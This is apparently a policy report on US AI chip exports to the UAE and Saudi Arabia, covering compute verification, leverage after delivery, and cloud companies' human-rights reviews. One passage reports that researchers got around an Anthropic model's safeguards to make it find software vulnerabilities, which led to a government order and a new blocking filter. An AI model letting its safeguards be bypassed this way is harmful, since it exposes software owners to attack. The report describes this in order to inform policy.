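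Researchers have tried to infer from the outside what kind of work a data center is doing. Ansari describes classifiers, programs trained on records of past jobs, that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They used signs such as power consumption, network traffic, and processor and memory use. The tests took place in data centers whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

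Fleet Intelligence collects some of the same signals. NVIDIA (2026) lists power, temperature, utilization, memory traffic and the condition of the links between chips. The software can also check whether anyone has altered a chip's firmware. From these readings, an auditor could tell that a rack had been busy all night, but not whether it had been processing insurance claims or private letters.

Other proposals would build the record into the chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts the calculations it performs, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and someone with access to the firmware might tamper with them. A more secure design uses a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to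 spread widely. Most chips bought for the Gulf in 2026 will be obsolete by then.

These designs mostly serve purposes other than enforcing human-rights conditions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that stop after a set number of calculations, to block the training of dangerously powerful models. Like a cap on the number of chips, this limit would still leave a government enough computing power to read its population's messages.

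### Why surveillance is harder to spot than training

Training a frontier model keeps thousands of linked chips running at high load for weeks, so it stands out in power and network records. Using AI to read people's messages involves many small, separate requests that a few chips can handle, and a bank's customer-service system produces the same pattern. The 116 chips that could read a small country's messages would draw about 0.4 megawatts in a G42 data center that draws about 110 megawatts.

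Power meters are already an imprecise way to detect the training of smaller models. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what one modern server rack uses.

Even a good classifier would struggle to detect surveillance if it made up very few of a data center's jobs. Suppose a classifier recognized surveillance with 95% accuracy, and a data center ran 1,000 language-model jobs, one of which was surveillance. The classifier would probably flag that job, along with about 50 innocent ones. Auditors would then have to open the customers' data to tell them apart, which hospitals and banks would resist. A hardware log wouldn't separate surveillance from innocent use either. It might prove that a particular Arabic model had processed 10 billion tokens, but the same model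 could be processing complaints to a phone company or messages intercepted from its customers' phones.

If auditors came close to discovering the abuse, the agency could also switch to running an open model on older servers, Chinese chips or consumer graphics cards, none of which report to Nvidia or BIS. Close inspection of the licensed data center could therefore keep American technology from being used in the abuse without stopping the abuse. Training a frontier model is much harder to move, because few places have enough suitable chips.

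### How Microsoft learned about the Azure recordings

Microsoft was far better placed to detect surveillance than BIS would be in Abu Dhabi. The company stored Unit 8200's recordings of Palestinians' calls in its own data center, and employee protests over its work for the Israeli military had given it a reason to look.

Microsoft's May 2025 review reported no evidence of harm, after Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, but that does not explain why the review missed the program, because the recordings were on Microsoft's servers.

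The news stories that exposed the program in August drew on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents. The Guardian then reported that some executives worried that staff in Israel had not disclosed everything they knew during the earlier review. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a new review.

The second review did not open the unit's files either, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. Investigators examined the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, such as the amount of Azure storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services in September but kept its other contracts with the ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president,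 thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

The business records already existed in May, but investigators did not know which unit, which country and what kind of data to look for until August. That lead came from people who knew about the program and had told reporters, not from automated checks, routine audits or any government's export officers.

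A text archive would be harder to detect than an archive of recorded speech. Microsoft could see the storage in this case because the recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes. A year of messages from 10 million people, at ten bytes a token, would fill about 37 terabytes, less than half a percent of that.

Outsiders can sometimes detect diversion. C4ADS used trade records, and Lava scanned the internet for unprotected monitoring pages. Neither method would reveal that the chips were being used to search private messages. Paying insiders for information might, and the Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report smuggling. Whistleblowers would get 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, along with protection from retaliation, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill rewards reports of export violations, so an engineer who exposed political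 surveillance might qualify only if a license or rule had forbidden it. American protections would also do little for an engineer whom the Emirati police could arrest.

### What a realistic condition could verify

The table assumes that Washington writes the strongest terms a willing operator could carry out with the technology of December 2026.

| Question | Data center run by a US company | Data center run by G42 |
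|---|---|---|
| Are the chips still there? | Yes, with surprise visits and signed location readings | Yes, if the UAE admits inspectors and G42 keeps the software running |
| Who are the direct customers? | Yes, from contracts and payments that BIS can demand | Only as far as G42's records are honest |
| Whom do those customers serve? | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Is anyone using the chips for political surveillance? | Sometimes, for hosted models or after a tip | Almost never without an insider |

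In a data center run by Microsoft or Oracle, the most useful condition would bar named users. The operator would agree not to serve listed Emirati security agencies or their contractors. It would report its government customers and their chip-hours to BIS, and let an independent auditor check the report against its accounts. If it also hosted the model, it could scan requests for signs of mass surveillance and keep the logs for a fixed period. It would also have to investigate credible reports of abuse and tell BIS what it found. These measures could establish with some confidence that the listed agencies were not customers, but not that no customer was reading intercepted messages, since a contractor could lie about its work and encrypt its data. Because BIS no longer requires a license for these companies' Emirati data centers, BIS would have to make the condition part of their license-free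 access.

A G42 data center could meet the same terms on paper. BIS could count the chips just as well and check whether the hours G42 reported selling matched the power and activity readings. But a surveillance job that used 0.3% of the chips would hardly affect the totals, and idle chips are common. Nearly 60% of the 12,000 processors that Lava found worldwide reported no activity when it looked. G42 could also enter the job under another customer's name, and only its own staff would know.

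American law might reach the evidence if the data center became a "data embassy", which would put the data stored there under US jurisdiction. Just Security noted in 2025 that commentators had proposed this for the Gulf, but it was unclear whether American officials or their local partners would accept it. Even if they did, an Emirati intelligence agency would be the customer least likely to store its data there.

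Under BIS's November rule for G42, a data center's refusal to answer questions about its customers counts against the exporter. BIS could still apply the same approach to a human-rights condition, treating a refused inspection, a missing customer record or a gap in the monitoring data as a breach even without proof of surveillance. Inspectors can confirm a refusal much more easily than they can confirm what data a model has processed. The penalty would be the loss of future chips, and BIS could use G42's April 2027 deadline to ask for these terms.

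## How much leverage the seller keeps after delivery

The usual penalty for breaking a condition on AI chips is the loss of future chips. That threat gives the seller leverage only while the buyer wants the next shipment more than it wants to break the condition.

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described a similar problem, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a mining company builds a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host government offers generous terms. Afterward the company cannot move the mine, and the government can raise taxes, demand a share or seize the whole business. According to a count cited in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990), governments in 76 developing countries forced the foreign owners of at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976.

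Vernon's theory fits mines better than factories. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews research showing that foreign manufacturers often kept their bargaining power, particularly in high-technology industries, because the host country still wanted their next products. In Mexico, the government had the most bargaining power when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter the market. Later, local suppliers and dealers came to depend on the carmakers.

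AI chips resemble cars more than copper, since better ones keep arriving. But unlike Vernon's mining company, Nvidia already has its money and does not fear losing property. Washington can still lose its say over how the buyer uses the chips.

### What the buyer still needs

A Gulf company that owns GB300 chips can run them without further help from the United States, but it will eventually want newer ones. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training models, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals.

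The Carnegie analysts estimate that the hardware lasts three to five years and that a GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Nvidia released those two chips roughly two years apart. If that pace continues, a chip will have 40% of the newest chip's performance after two years, a quarter after three and a tenth after five. Without newer chips, a company trying to match the leading American developers would fall behind within two or three years.

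Old chips remain useful for some work, especially where electricity is cheap. A security agency that needs about a hundred chips to read a small country's messages can run them until they fail. Withholding new chips would therefore hinder the ambitions of G42 and Humain much more than police work. The rulers who control these companies also control the police, so a threat to G42 could still restrain the police, but only if the ruler cares more about G42's growth than about watching his critics.

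Large clusters also need repairs, and replacement processors and network parts come from Nvidia and its server makers. An owner can stock spares or strip idle racks for parts, so a cluster would shrink slowly if suppliers cut it off. Without software updates, the chips would keep working, but security flaws would accumulate and some newer models might not run.

The buyer depends more heavily on cloud software. Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, sells a "sovereign" cloud that keeps data under Emirati controls but runs on Microsoft's Azure. It supports more than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). Those agencies could switch systems, but they would have to rebuild services that their staff and the public use every day.

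Gulf data centers also need American customers, who are meant to use much of the Abu Dhabi campus. On November 20, 2026, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad (The National, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf*, 2026). Such a tax could cause G42 to lose tenants. It would also leave more of the region's market to Gulf companies, and a data center operator with no American tenants has less to lose by defying Washington.

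### Withholding the next batch

Thomas and Worrall modeled an investor and a host government whose contract no court can enforce. If they deal only once, the host would take everything, so the investor stays away. If they expect to keep dealing, the host keeps its word as long as future investment is worth more to it than what it could seize today.

In their model a breach is obvious, because a government cannot seize a factory in secret. It can misuse chips in secret, so a rough version of their condition for chips has to include the chance that the seller finds out. The buyer keeps its promise when:

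gain from breaking the promise < chance of discovery × value of future deliveries

Suppose future chips are worth $10 billion to a ruler, and the seller threatens to withhold them if he breaches a condition. If the seller would certainly discover a breach, the threat outweighs any breach worth less than $10 billion to him. If the chance of discovery is 5%, it outweighs only breaches worth less than $500 million. A ruler who thinks surveillance keeps him in power may value it at far more than that. Diversion of whole racks is easier to discover, so the same threat enforces a security condition against diversion better than a ban on political surveillance.

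The size of the threat also depends on how many chips the buyer already has. Suppose it receives 35,000 chips a year, the number Washington approved for G42 in November 2025. The table shows how much of its computing power it would go without in the coming year if the seller withheld the next batch.

| Batches already delivered | Chips never wear out or improve | Chips last four years, no improvement | Chips last four years, each batch 58% faster than the last |
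|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 8 | 11% | 25% | 44% |

The seller's threat to stop sales shrinks as the buyer accumulates chips, but it stops shrinking after the third batch because chips wear out. If they lasted forever, the threat would fade toward nothing, just as a halt on new bombs means little to an air force with full depots. Improvements in new chips keep the threat larger still (a 58% annual improvement yields 2.5 times the performance in two years).

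A cutoff also takes effect slowly. In the last column, a buyer that lost all deliveries after the fourth batch would have 44% less compute than planned in the first year, 71% less in the second and 89% less in the third. But on the day of the cutoff, all its machines would still be running. The seller would have to maintain the cutoff for a year or more, through any war or election in between, before the buyer suffered much.

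Thomas and Worrall concluded that an investor does best to start small and let investment grow, so that the host always has more to look forward to. The political scientist Theodore Moran found that some chemical companies built in stages, against engineering logic, to have "something new to offer when host authorities pressed in". Washington could do the same by approving a modest batch of chips each year and keeping the newest for later.

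Large early deliveries reduce the seller's leverage. A buyer that received four years' supply at once could ignore threats to withhold the next batch for most of that time. The agreement to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028 therefore gives Washington more leverage if the chips arrive steadily than if most arrive early. After the final delivery, Qatar's reason to honor the terms will depend on whether it expects another agreement.

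A seller can also use up its leverage by imposing the whole penalty at once. Sri Lanka nationalized some of the foreign oil companies' distribution facilities in 1962, and the United States suspended aid the next year. The Sri Lankan government then took over nearly all the remaining foreign petroleum marketing. Thomas and Worrall write that the government, having lost its aid, "had nothing further to lose". If a seller held back only part of a shipment and kept the rest on offer, a Gulf government would still have something to lose.

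### Data centers that American companies run

American-run data centers come closest to Vernon's case. Microsoft cannot easily move a facility out of the UAE, and the host controls the power supply, the work permits and the police. If the Emirati government wanted more than the original terms allowed, it could demand customer records or an audit exemption for a ministry's account.

Investors have sometimes protected themselves by making it harmful for the other party to break an agreement. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. Microsoft has similar protection against G42, because it can pursue G42's assets in other countries and because G42 wants Microsoft's help with American regulators.

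The US government also keeps its legal power over American operators as chips age. It can order Microsoft to stop serving a customer in Abu Dhabi years after the servers arrive. For chips that G42 owns, Washington depends on export rules that still apply to the hardware after the sale. The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers works this way, and a company that sells chips without a license must warn the data center that a later change of use may need permission, according to The National Law Review.

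The rule will soon give some evidence of whether Washington can tighten terms on chips already installed. Data centers that were supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", Legal 500 reports, so the main threat is again the loss of later chips. BIS has not explained what happens to operators whose applications are still pending when the period ends.

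### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Buyers of access to a hosted model have no copy to keep using once that access ends. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

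Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

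Foreign governments lost access as quickly as everyone else. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A Gulf ministry that relied on either model would have lost it too. Anthropic's older models stayed available, however.

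This is strong evidence that the seller can cut off a hosted model immediately, but much weaker evidence that a cutoff would change how a foreign government behaves, because the department was pressing an American company to fix a security problem and asked nothing of foreign users. The concessions came from Anthropic. The ban on all foreigners was also hard to sustain because it cut off American customers too. Cutting off one named ministry would hurt the seller far less, and Anthropic already bans individual accounts.

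The Commerce Department's legal authority was also uncertain. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied to foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. If a court ruled that the department could not regulate remote access, Washington could still press a company to end a customer's access but could not order it to under that authority.

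If a copy of the model weights had been on G42's servers, Anthropic could have told G42 to delete it, but G42 could have kept running it. If Microsoft had run the servers, its staff could have obeyed the order unless the Emirati authorities stopped them. A copied model also becomes outdated because its holder gets no later versions, so the seller's remaining leverage would resemble its leverage over chips.

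A sudden cutoff gives other customers a reason to want their own copies. Chatham House reported soon afterward that many countries were looking for more control over the technology they depend on. David Bach, who heads the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that companies increasingly want "sovereign clouds", partly to keep operating if a service is interrupted. Each cutoff may therefore weaken Washington's quickest form of leverage.

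### Leverage in the other direction

The Gulf states can also withhold things the United States wants. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Emirati officials had at first lobbied against the war. Once it began, they asked the White House directly for better trade status, pointing out that India's had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner, and the UAE received better status in July. An American official said the UAE had shown it was a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States.

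American companies also have money at stake. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) points out that cutting off G42's chips would hurt two shareholders with influence in Washington, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Abu Dhabi's AI fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. AI companies are supporting much of the American stock market, which gives the administration another reason to avoid a quarrel with their investors.

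The president's financial disclosures for 2025 showed $263 million from the sale of a stake in his family's crypto company to an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or the company's executives.

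By Vernon's logic, Washington also has power over Emirati property in the United States. The UAE's American investments include Core42's data center in New York, which the company is expanding from 18 to 60 megawatts, and another 20 megawatts it has leased in Minneapolis. American courts and regulators have authority over these investments, and the UAE cannot easily move them home.

Both governments therefore have a lot to lose from a serious break, which probably makes each cautious about small provocations. But it also makes Washington less likely to threaten a break over an imprisoned dissident. Carrying out that threat would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, so the threat is hard to believe unless the dispute matters a great deal to American officials. The administration has said it does not want to lecture Gulf rulers about how they govern.

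### G42's April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their license-free status. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how to meet it. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. It might also be able to put its most sensitive work into a separate unit under an American-controlled board.

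Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. In early November, G42 said only that it already had American shareholders and subsidiaries and would comply with all applicable requirements.

The experts offered several explanations for the deadline. It may let Washington withdraw if technology reaches China, or give Washington something to trade for Emirati investment. Trump may also want a stake in G42, since his administration has taken one in Intel and a "golden share" with special rights in US Steel. None of these explanations concerns how people in the UAE are treated.

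The deadline gives the seller limited leverage. If G42's status lapsed, it would again have to apply for a license for each purchase, but BIS reviews most applications to send AI chips to the UAE with a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500. G42 would lose speed and certainty, which matter when a new generation of chips is on sale, but it would probably still get chips. It would also keep everything it had bought since July 2026. The rule doesn't limit those purchases, so G42 has a strong incentive to buy as many chips as it can before April.

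The deadline still helps anyone who wants new conditions, because G42's privilege ends if officials do nothing. Emirati ministries and security services, however, keep their access unless BIS amends its rule, which would mean openly downgrading a wartime partner. Washington still has some leverage over them through weapons, because when Steptoe reviewed the July change, the State Department had not granted the UAE matching exemptions from its arms export rules.

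American ownership would give Washington leverage over G42 that does not depend on future shipments. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from a US company wherever it is stored, so American ownership would hurt G42's business of selling "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data outside American reach. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that it would "fatally compromise the core pitch". An Emirati security agency could avoid this access by using its own license-free chips, so American ownership might expose G42's commercial customers to more scrutiny than it would the agencies that worry rights groups.

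Congress may make renewal more uncomfortable. Democrats take control in January 2027, and some promised before the election to investigate whether the crypto investment influenced chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects the conversation to change but not the policy, because American cloud companies and the Gulf depend on each other. The UAE can also point to the pledge it made in November 2026, with eight other US partners, to safeguard sensitive AI technology. The secretary of commerce makes the decision and could renew G42's status with no new terms.

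### Saudi Arabia's revocable licenses

Washington has kept more leverage over Riyadh, because Humain still buys under licenses that BIS can revoke. Revoking them would stop chips that have not shipped but would not bring back those already delivered. The license conditions continue to bind Humain's use of the delivered chips.

Humain is also at an early stage of its expansion. According to The National, it aims for more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2034, which would take about 70 projects the size of its latest one with Nvidia. If American chips fill most of them, BIS will have many chances to add a condition or withhold a batch while Humain still has far more to gain than it has received.

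So far Washington has used these chances to set security terms. Saudi officials can also see that Abu Dhabi escaped the licensing process by fighting Iran alongside the United States and promising to invest in the American economy. If Riyadh wants the same treatment, that example gives it a reason to offer military help and money, but not to release prisoners.

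## Human-rights reviews by cloud companies opening in the Gulf

An American company that runs a Gulf data center can set its own human-rights terms, regardless of what the US government requires. Google and Microsoft say independent experts reviewed the risks of their Saudi data centers. Neither company has published its review.

### Why the location of a cloud region matters

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area from which customers rent storage, software and computing power. Amazon's new region in Chile, for example, has three "availability zones" with separate power and cooling, so that if one fails, the others keep running, according to El Cronista's *The US will invest more than $4 billion to build data centers* (2026).

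Cloud customers choose where their data is stored. Storing it nearby gives faster responses and lets banks and ministries follow rules that keep data inside the country, but it also puts the servers and some of the staff within reach of the local police. SMEX's *Mapping Tech Companies’ Cloud Expansion in the Gulf*, which covers nine American and Chinese companies, warns that host governments could gain legal control over a massive amount of data from across the region.

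A government can also get user data through a company's employees. In 2019 the US Justice Department accused two Twitter employees of spying for Saudi Arabia, and investigators believe they passed on data that identified critics of the state, according to Data Center Dynamics. Both men had worked in the United States, so a company can face this risk without a Saudi data center. But an engineer who lives in Dammam with his family would find it much harder to refuse the government.

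Rights groups have mostly worried that the state will demand other people's data from the cloud company. AI adds to a different risk, which comes from having the state as a customer. Microsoft (2026) announced that its Saudi region would offer cloud and AI services to "government and private sector organizations".

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They give states a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, and give companies a responsibility to respect human rights even where the state does not. A company should meet that responsibility in five steps:

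1. Assess how its business could harm people, and consult those people or groups that can speak for them.
2. Act on the findings by stopping its own harmful conduct and using its influence over others, such as customers.
3. Track whether the measures work.
4. Report on them in enough detail for outsiders to judge, leaving out facts that would endanger someone.
5. Help to provide a remedy if it caused or contributed to harm.

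For a Saudi cloud region, the first step would mean talking to Saudi dissidents, most of whom can speak safely only from abroad.

A cloud company's duty to provide a remedy depends on how closely it was involved in the harm. If it gave the police an anonymous critic's account records and they jailed him, it probably contributed to the harm. If a ministry rented the company's servers and used its own software to identify the critic, the harm may be only "directly linked" to the company's services. The company should then put pressure on the ministry, and consider ending the service if that fails, but it doesn't owe the critic a remedy. If it knew what the ministry was doing and kept providing the service, it could become a contributor to the harm.

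When local law conflicts with international human rights, a company should look for ways to honor those rights as far as it can. The Principles do not forbid it from opening in a repressive country.

### The laws a review has to face

Saudi Arabia's 2007 cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. Its data protection law, in force since 2023, restricts what companies do with personal information but lets them disclose it to public bodies for security purposes. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* calls such "security reasons" overly broad and ill-defined. A 2017 counterterrorism law also lets prosecutors and the state security agency monitor communications without a judge's approval.

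The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law sets a minimum of one year in prison for spreading false rumors online, and two years during a crisis. Its data protection law, issued the same year, exempts government data and personal data held by the security and judicial authorities, so residents can't use it to challenge what the police do with their messages.

Under laws like these, a demand for a critic's data can be legal in the country and still violate international standards, so a company that promises only to reject unlawful requests gives critics little protection. In 2021, Human Rights Watch asked Google how it would answer requests that were legal under Saudi law but not under international law.

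### What each company reviewed and published

Google announced its Saudi region in December 2020 under an agreement with Aramco, the state oil company. The next month Access Now and a Canadian legal clinic asked what data the region would hold and what access the government would have. According to Access Now (2021), Google replied that an independent assessment had taken place and that it had taken steps in response, but did not name them. Google had deleted mentions of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, from its announcement. Snap said that only temporary copies of public content passed through Google's cloud.

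In May 2021, 39 organizations and individuals, including Amnesty International, called on Google to halt its planned Saudi cloud region. They wanted a new review that involved people at risk, and a list of the kinds of government requests Google would refuse, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Google opened the region in Dammam anyway in November 2023. Customers billed in Saudi Arabia must buy through CNTXT, Google's exclusive reseller there, according to آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a software developer's survey of Saudi cloud regions. CNTXT is a joint venture of Aramco, so the Saudi state partly owns the company that sells Google's cloud services to Saudi customers.

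In February 2023, Microsoft announced its plan to open a cloud region in the Gulf. When rights groups objected, it replied that the region would be consistent with its commitment to fundamental rights. Human Rights Watch (2023) and other organizations asked the company to publish the full findings of its human-rights review and to say which requests for personal data it would refuse.

Microsoft gave its fullest account in its 2025 proxy statement, the document that companies send to shareholders before a vote. An outside human-rights specialist had interviewed global and regional experts, identified the main risks and proposed ways to reduce them. Microsoft then decided that it could run the region responsibly. The company says it can limit a risky data center in three ways:

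- by withholding services, such as consumer products that collect personal data
- by withholding technologies, such as facial recognition
- by limiting access for higher-risk customers

It did not say which of these limits apply in Saudi Arabia. It also said it had "successfully negotiated with Governments" over how it would review police requests for data, but did not say whether the Saudi government was one of them. Without those details, outsiders cannot check the second and third steps of the Guiding Principles.

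Amazon announced a Saudi cloud region in March 2024. Access Now asked the company how it had assessed the risks and how it would protect people's data from unlawful government access, and described the answer as "brief, inadequate, and dismissive". In August 2026 Amazon said the region would open that December. Amazon will also provide up to 50 megawatts for an AI data center zone with Humain by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). The Saudi state owns Humain, so Amazon is in effect working with the government whose access to data concerned Access Now.

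Amazon plans to offer about 70 services in its Saudi cloud region, compared with more than 240 worldwide, its regional head told Asharq Al-Awsat (*«أمازون ويب سيرفيسز» لـ«الشرق الأوسط»: منطقة الرياض السحابية تنطلق في ديسمبر*, 2026). She gave no human-rights reason for the difference. New regions often start with fewer services, so the shorter list is probably not a human-rights safeguard.

Oracle has been in Saudi Arabia longest, with a region in Jeddah since 2020 and another in Riyadh. It markets them as a way to keep data and backups inside the country. SMEX included Oracle in its study and criticized the companies for giving no public evidence of human-rights impact assessments.

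| Company | Saudi region | Review | Services or data held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Dammam, open since November 2023 | Independent assessment, unpublished | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Dammam, due in November 2026, still "coming soon" on November 28 | Outside assessment, described in outline | General options named, none specified for Saudi Arabia |
| Amazon | Riyadh, due in December 2026 | No detailed answer to Access Now | About 70 services planned, no rights reason given |
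| Oracle | Jeddah and Riyadh, both open | No public evidence, according to SMEX | Not disclosed |

Companies have some reason for secrecy. If Microsoft published a list of Saudi requests it would refuse, the authorities could demand that it drop the list or could pressure local employees. This justifies withholding names and procedures, but not hiding whether the cloud region offers facial recognition, which any customer can see among the available services.

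### The shareholder votes

Shareholders have tried to force more disclosure. At the 2022 meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company, the campaign group SumOfUs proposed a report on data centers in countries with serious human-rights problems. The proposal received 17.31% of the votes, according to PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Data Center Siting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, but Alphabet's founders hold special shares that give them about half of all votes. Access Now's *Google’s plans in Saudi Arabia* reports that 57.6% of independent shareholders voted in favor. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, backed a similar proposal the next year, according to SumOfUs (2023).

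Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its shareholder votes are easier to interpret. A proposal for a report on its data centers in such countries won 32.03% of the vote at one annual meeting, a level experts generally regard as significant, according to Governance Intelligence. In December 2025 it won 27.48% (Microsoft, 2025). A separate proposal, for a report on whether the company's due diligence catches customers who misuse its AI and cloud services, won 26.34%. The other four outside proposals that year won between under 1% and about 13%.

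Microsoft's board opposed both reports as unnecessary. It said the company already published its policies and that independent assessors checked its work for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics. Those assessments examine how well Microsoft protects privacy and free expression across its business, so they are not a substitute for a published review of one Saudi data center.

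Microsoft shareholders will vote on both subjects again on December 8, 2026, and the board again recommends voting no, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). The investors behind the due-diligence proposal hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

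Even a majority shareholder vote would not bind the board, and shareholders may soon have less opportunity to bring proposals. In September 2026 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed ending the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals. Microsoft agreed to keep its current rules on proposals for one more year, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

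### How well the companies' defenses work

Cloud companies often cite encryption as a safeguard. They store data in scrambled form, and a customer can keep the key on its own equipment, outside the company's control. If the Saudi police order the company to hand over that customer's data, it can give them only the scrambled version.

Letting customers hold their own encryption keys works well for a German engineering firm that stores files in Dammam and keeps the key in Munich. It does little for a Saudi charity, because the police can order the charity to hand over the key. It also protects stored files better than data in use, because an AI service normally has to decrypt a question to answer it.

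If the customer is a security agency, holding its own key also makes abuse harder for the cloud company to detect.

Companies also promise to challenge improper requests. Microsoft says it checks whether requests are valid, legally binding and consistent with international human-rights norms. Twice a year it publishes the number of requests from each country and how many it rejected, so a sudden rise in Saudi requests would be visible to anyone. But if the Saudi government insisted, Microsoft would have to make its case in the same court system that has given people long prison terms for social media posts. The figures also exclude every case in which the police get the data from the customer, or from an employee acting in secret.

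Holding back services gives firmer protection, because a company can't be forced to hand over data it never stored. Microsoft says that in certain locations it serves only businesses or stores data outside the country. Serving only businesses gives limited protection, since businesses such as phone companies and hospitals hold the records of millions of people. Storing data abroad works better, but many customers want a Saudi cloud region because they have to keep data in the kingdom.

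Withholding facial recognition has a similar weakness, because a ministry that can rent ordinary servers can install its own recognition software. To prevent that, the company has to refuse the ministry as a customer, which is the limit that would matter most to Saudi dissidents. In June 2026, after its inquiry into the Israeli case, Microsoft promised stronger human-rights oversight of national security agencies that use its products, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026). Investor Advocates for Social Justice objects that the promised steps are general and have no deadlines.

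### OpenAI's commitments in the UAE

OpenAI has made broader promises than the cloud companies. It is working on Stargate UAE under OpenAI for Countries, a program it launched in May 2025 to spread what it called "democratic AI", including by preventing governments from using AI to amass control. OpenAI's published rules for its models also prohibit using them for persecution or mass surveillance. These commitments are general, and OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE contained no human-rights assessment.

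A special version of ChatGPT tests the promises. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported that the two companies were adapting the chatbot to the Emirati dialect and might restrict its content. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials confirmed that this version was for the government's own use, according to People Matters.

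The ordinary ChatGPT will stay available in the UAE, but OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law bans certain content. It will tell users when a topic breaks local rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. That is better than silent censorship because users know that something is missing. A civil servant who asks the government's version of ChatGPT about the 2024 mass trial might get the official account with no notice.

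None of these commitments covers what OpenAI would do if the Emirati police demanded a resident's conversations. This became more pressing in late 2025, when OpenAI began letting business customers store their data in the UAE. People tell chatbots things they would not post, so the logs could be more revealing than the social media posts that Gulf prosecutors already use.

Because OpenAI hosts its own models, it could spot abuse more easily than a company that rents out servers. Whether it would close an Emirati ministry's account, in a data center that G42 owns and paid for, depends more on its willingness than its ability.

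### Whether any law requires a review

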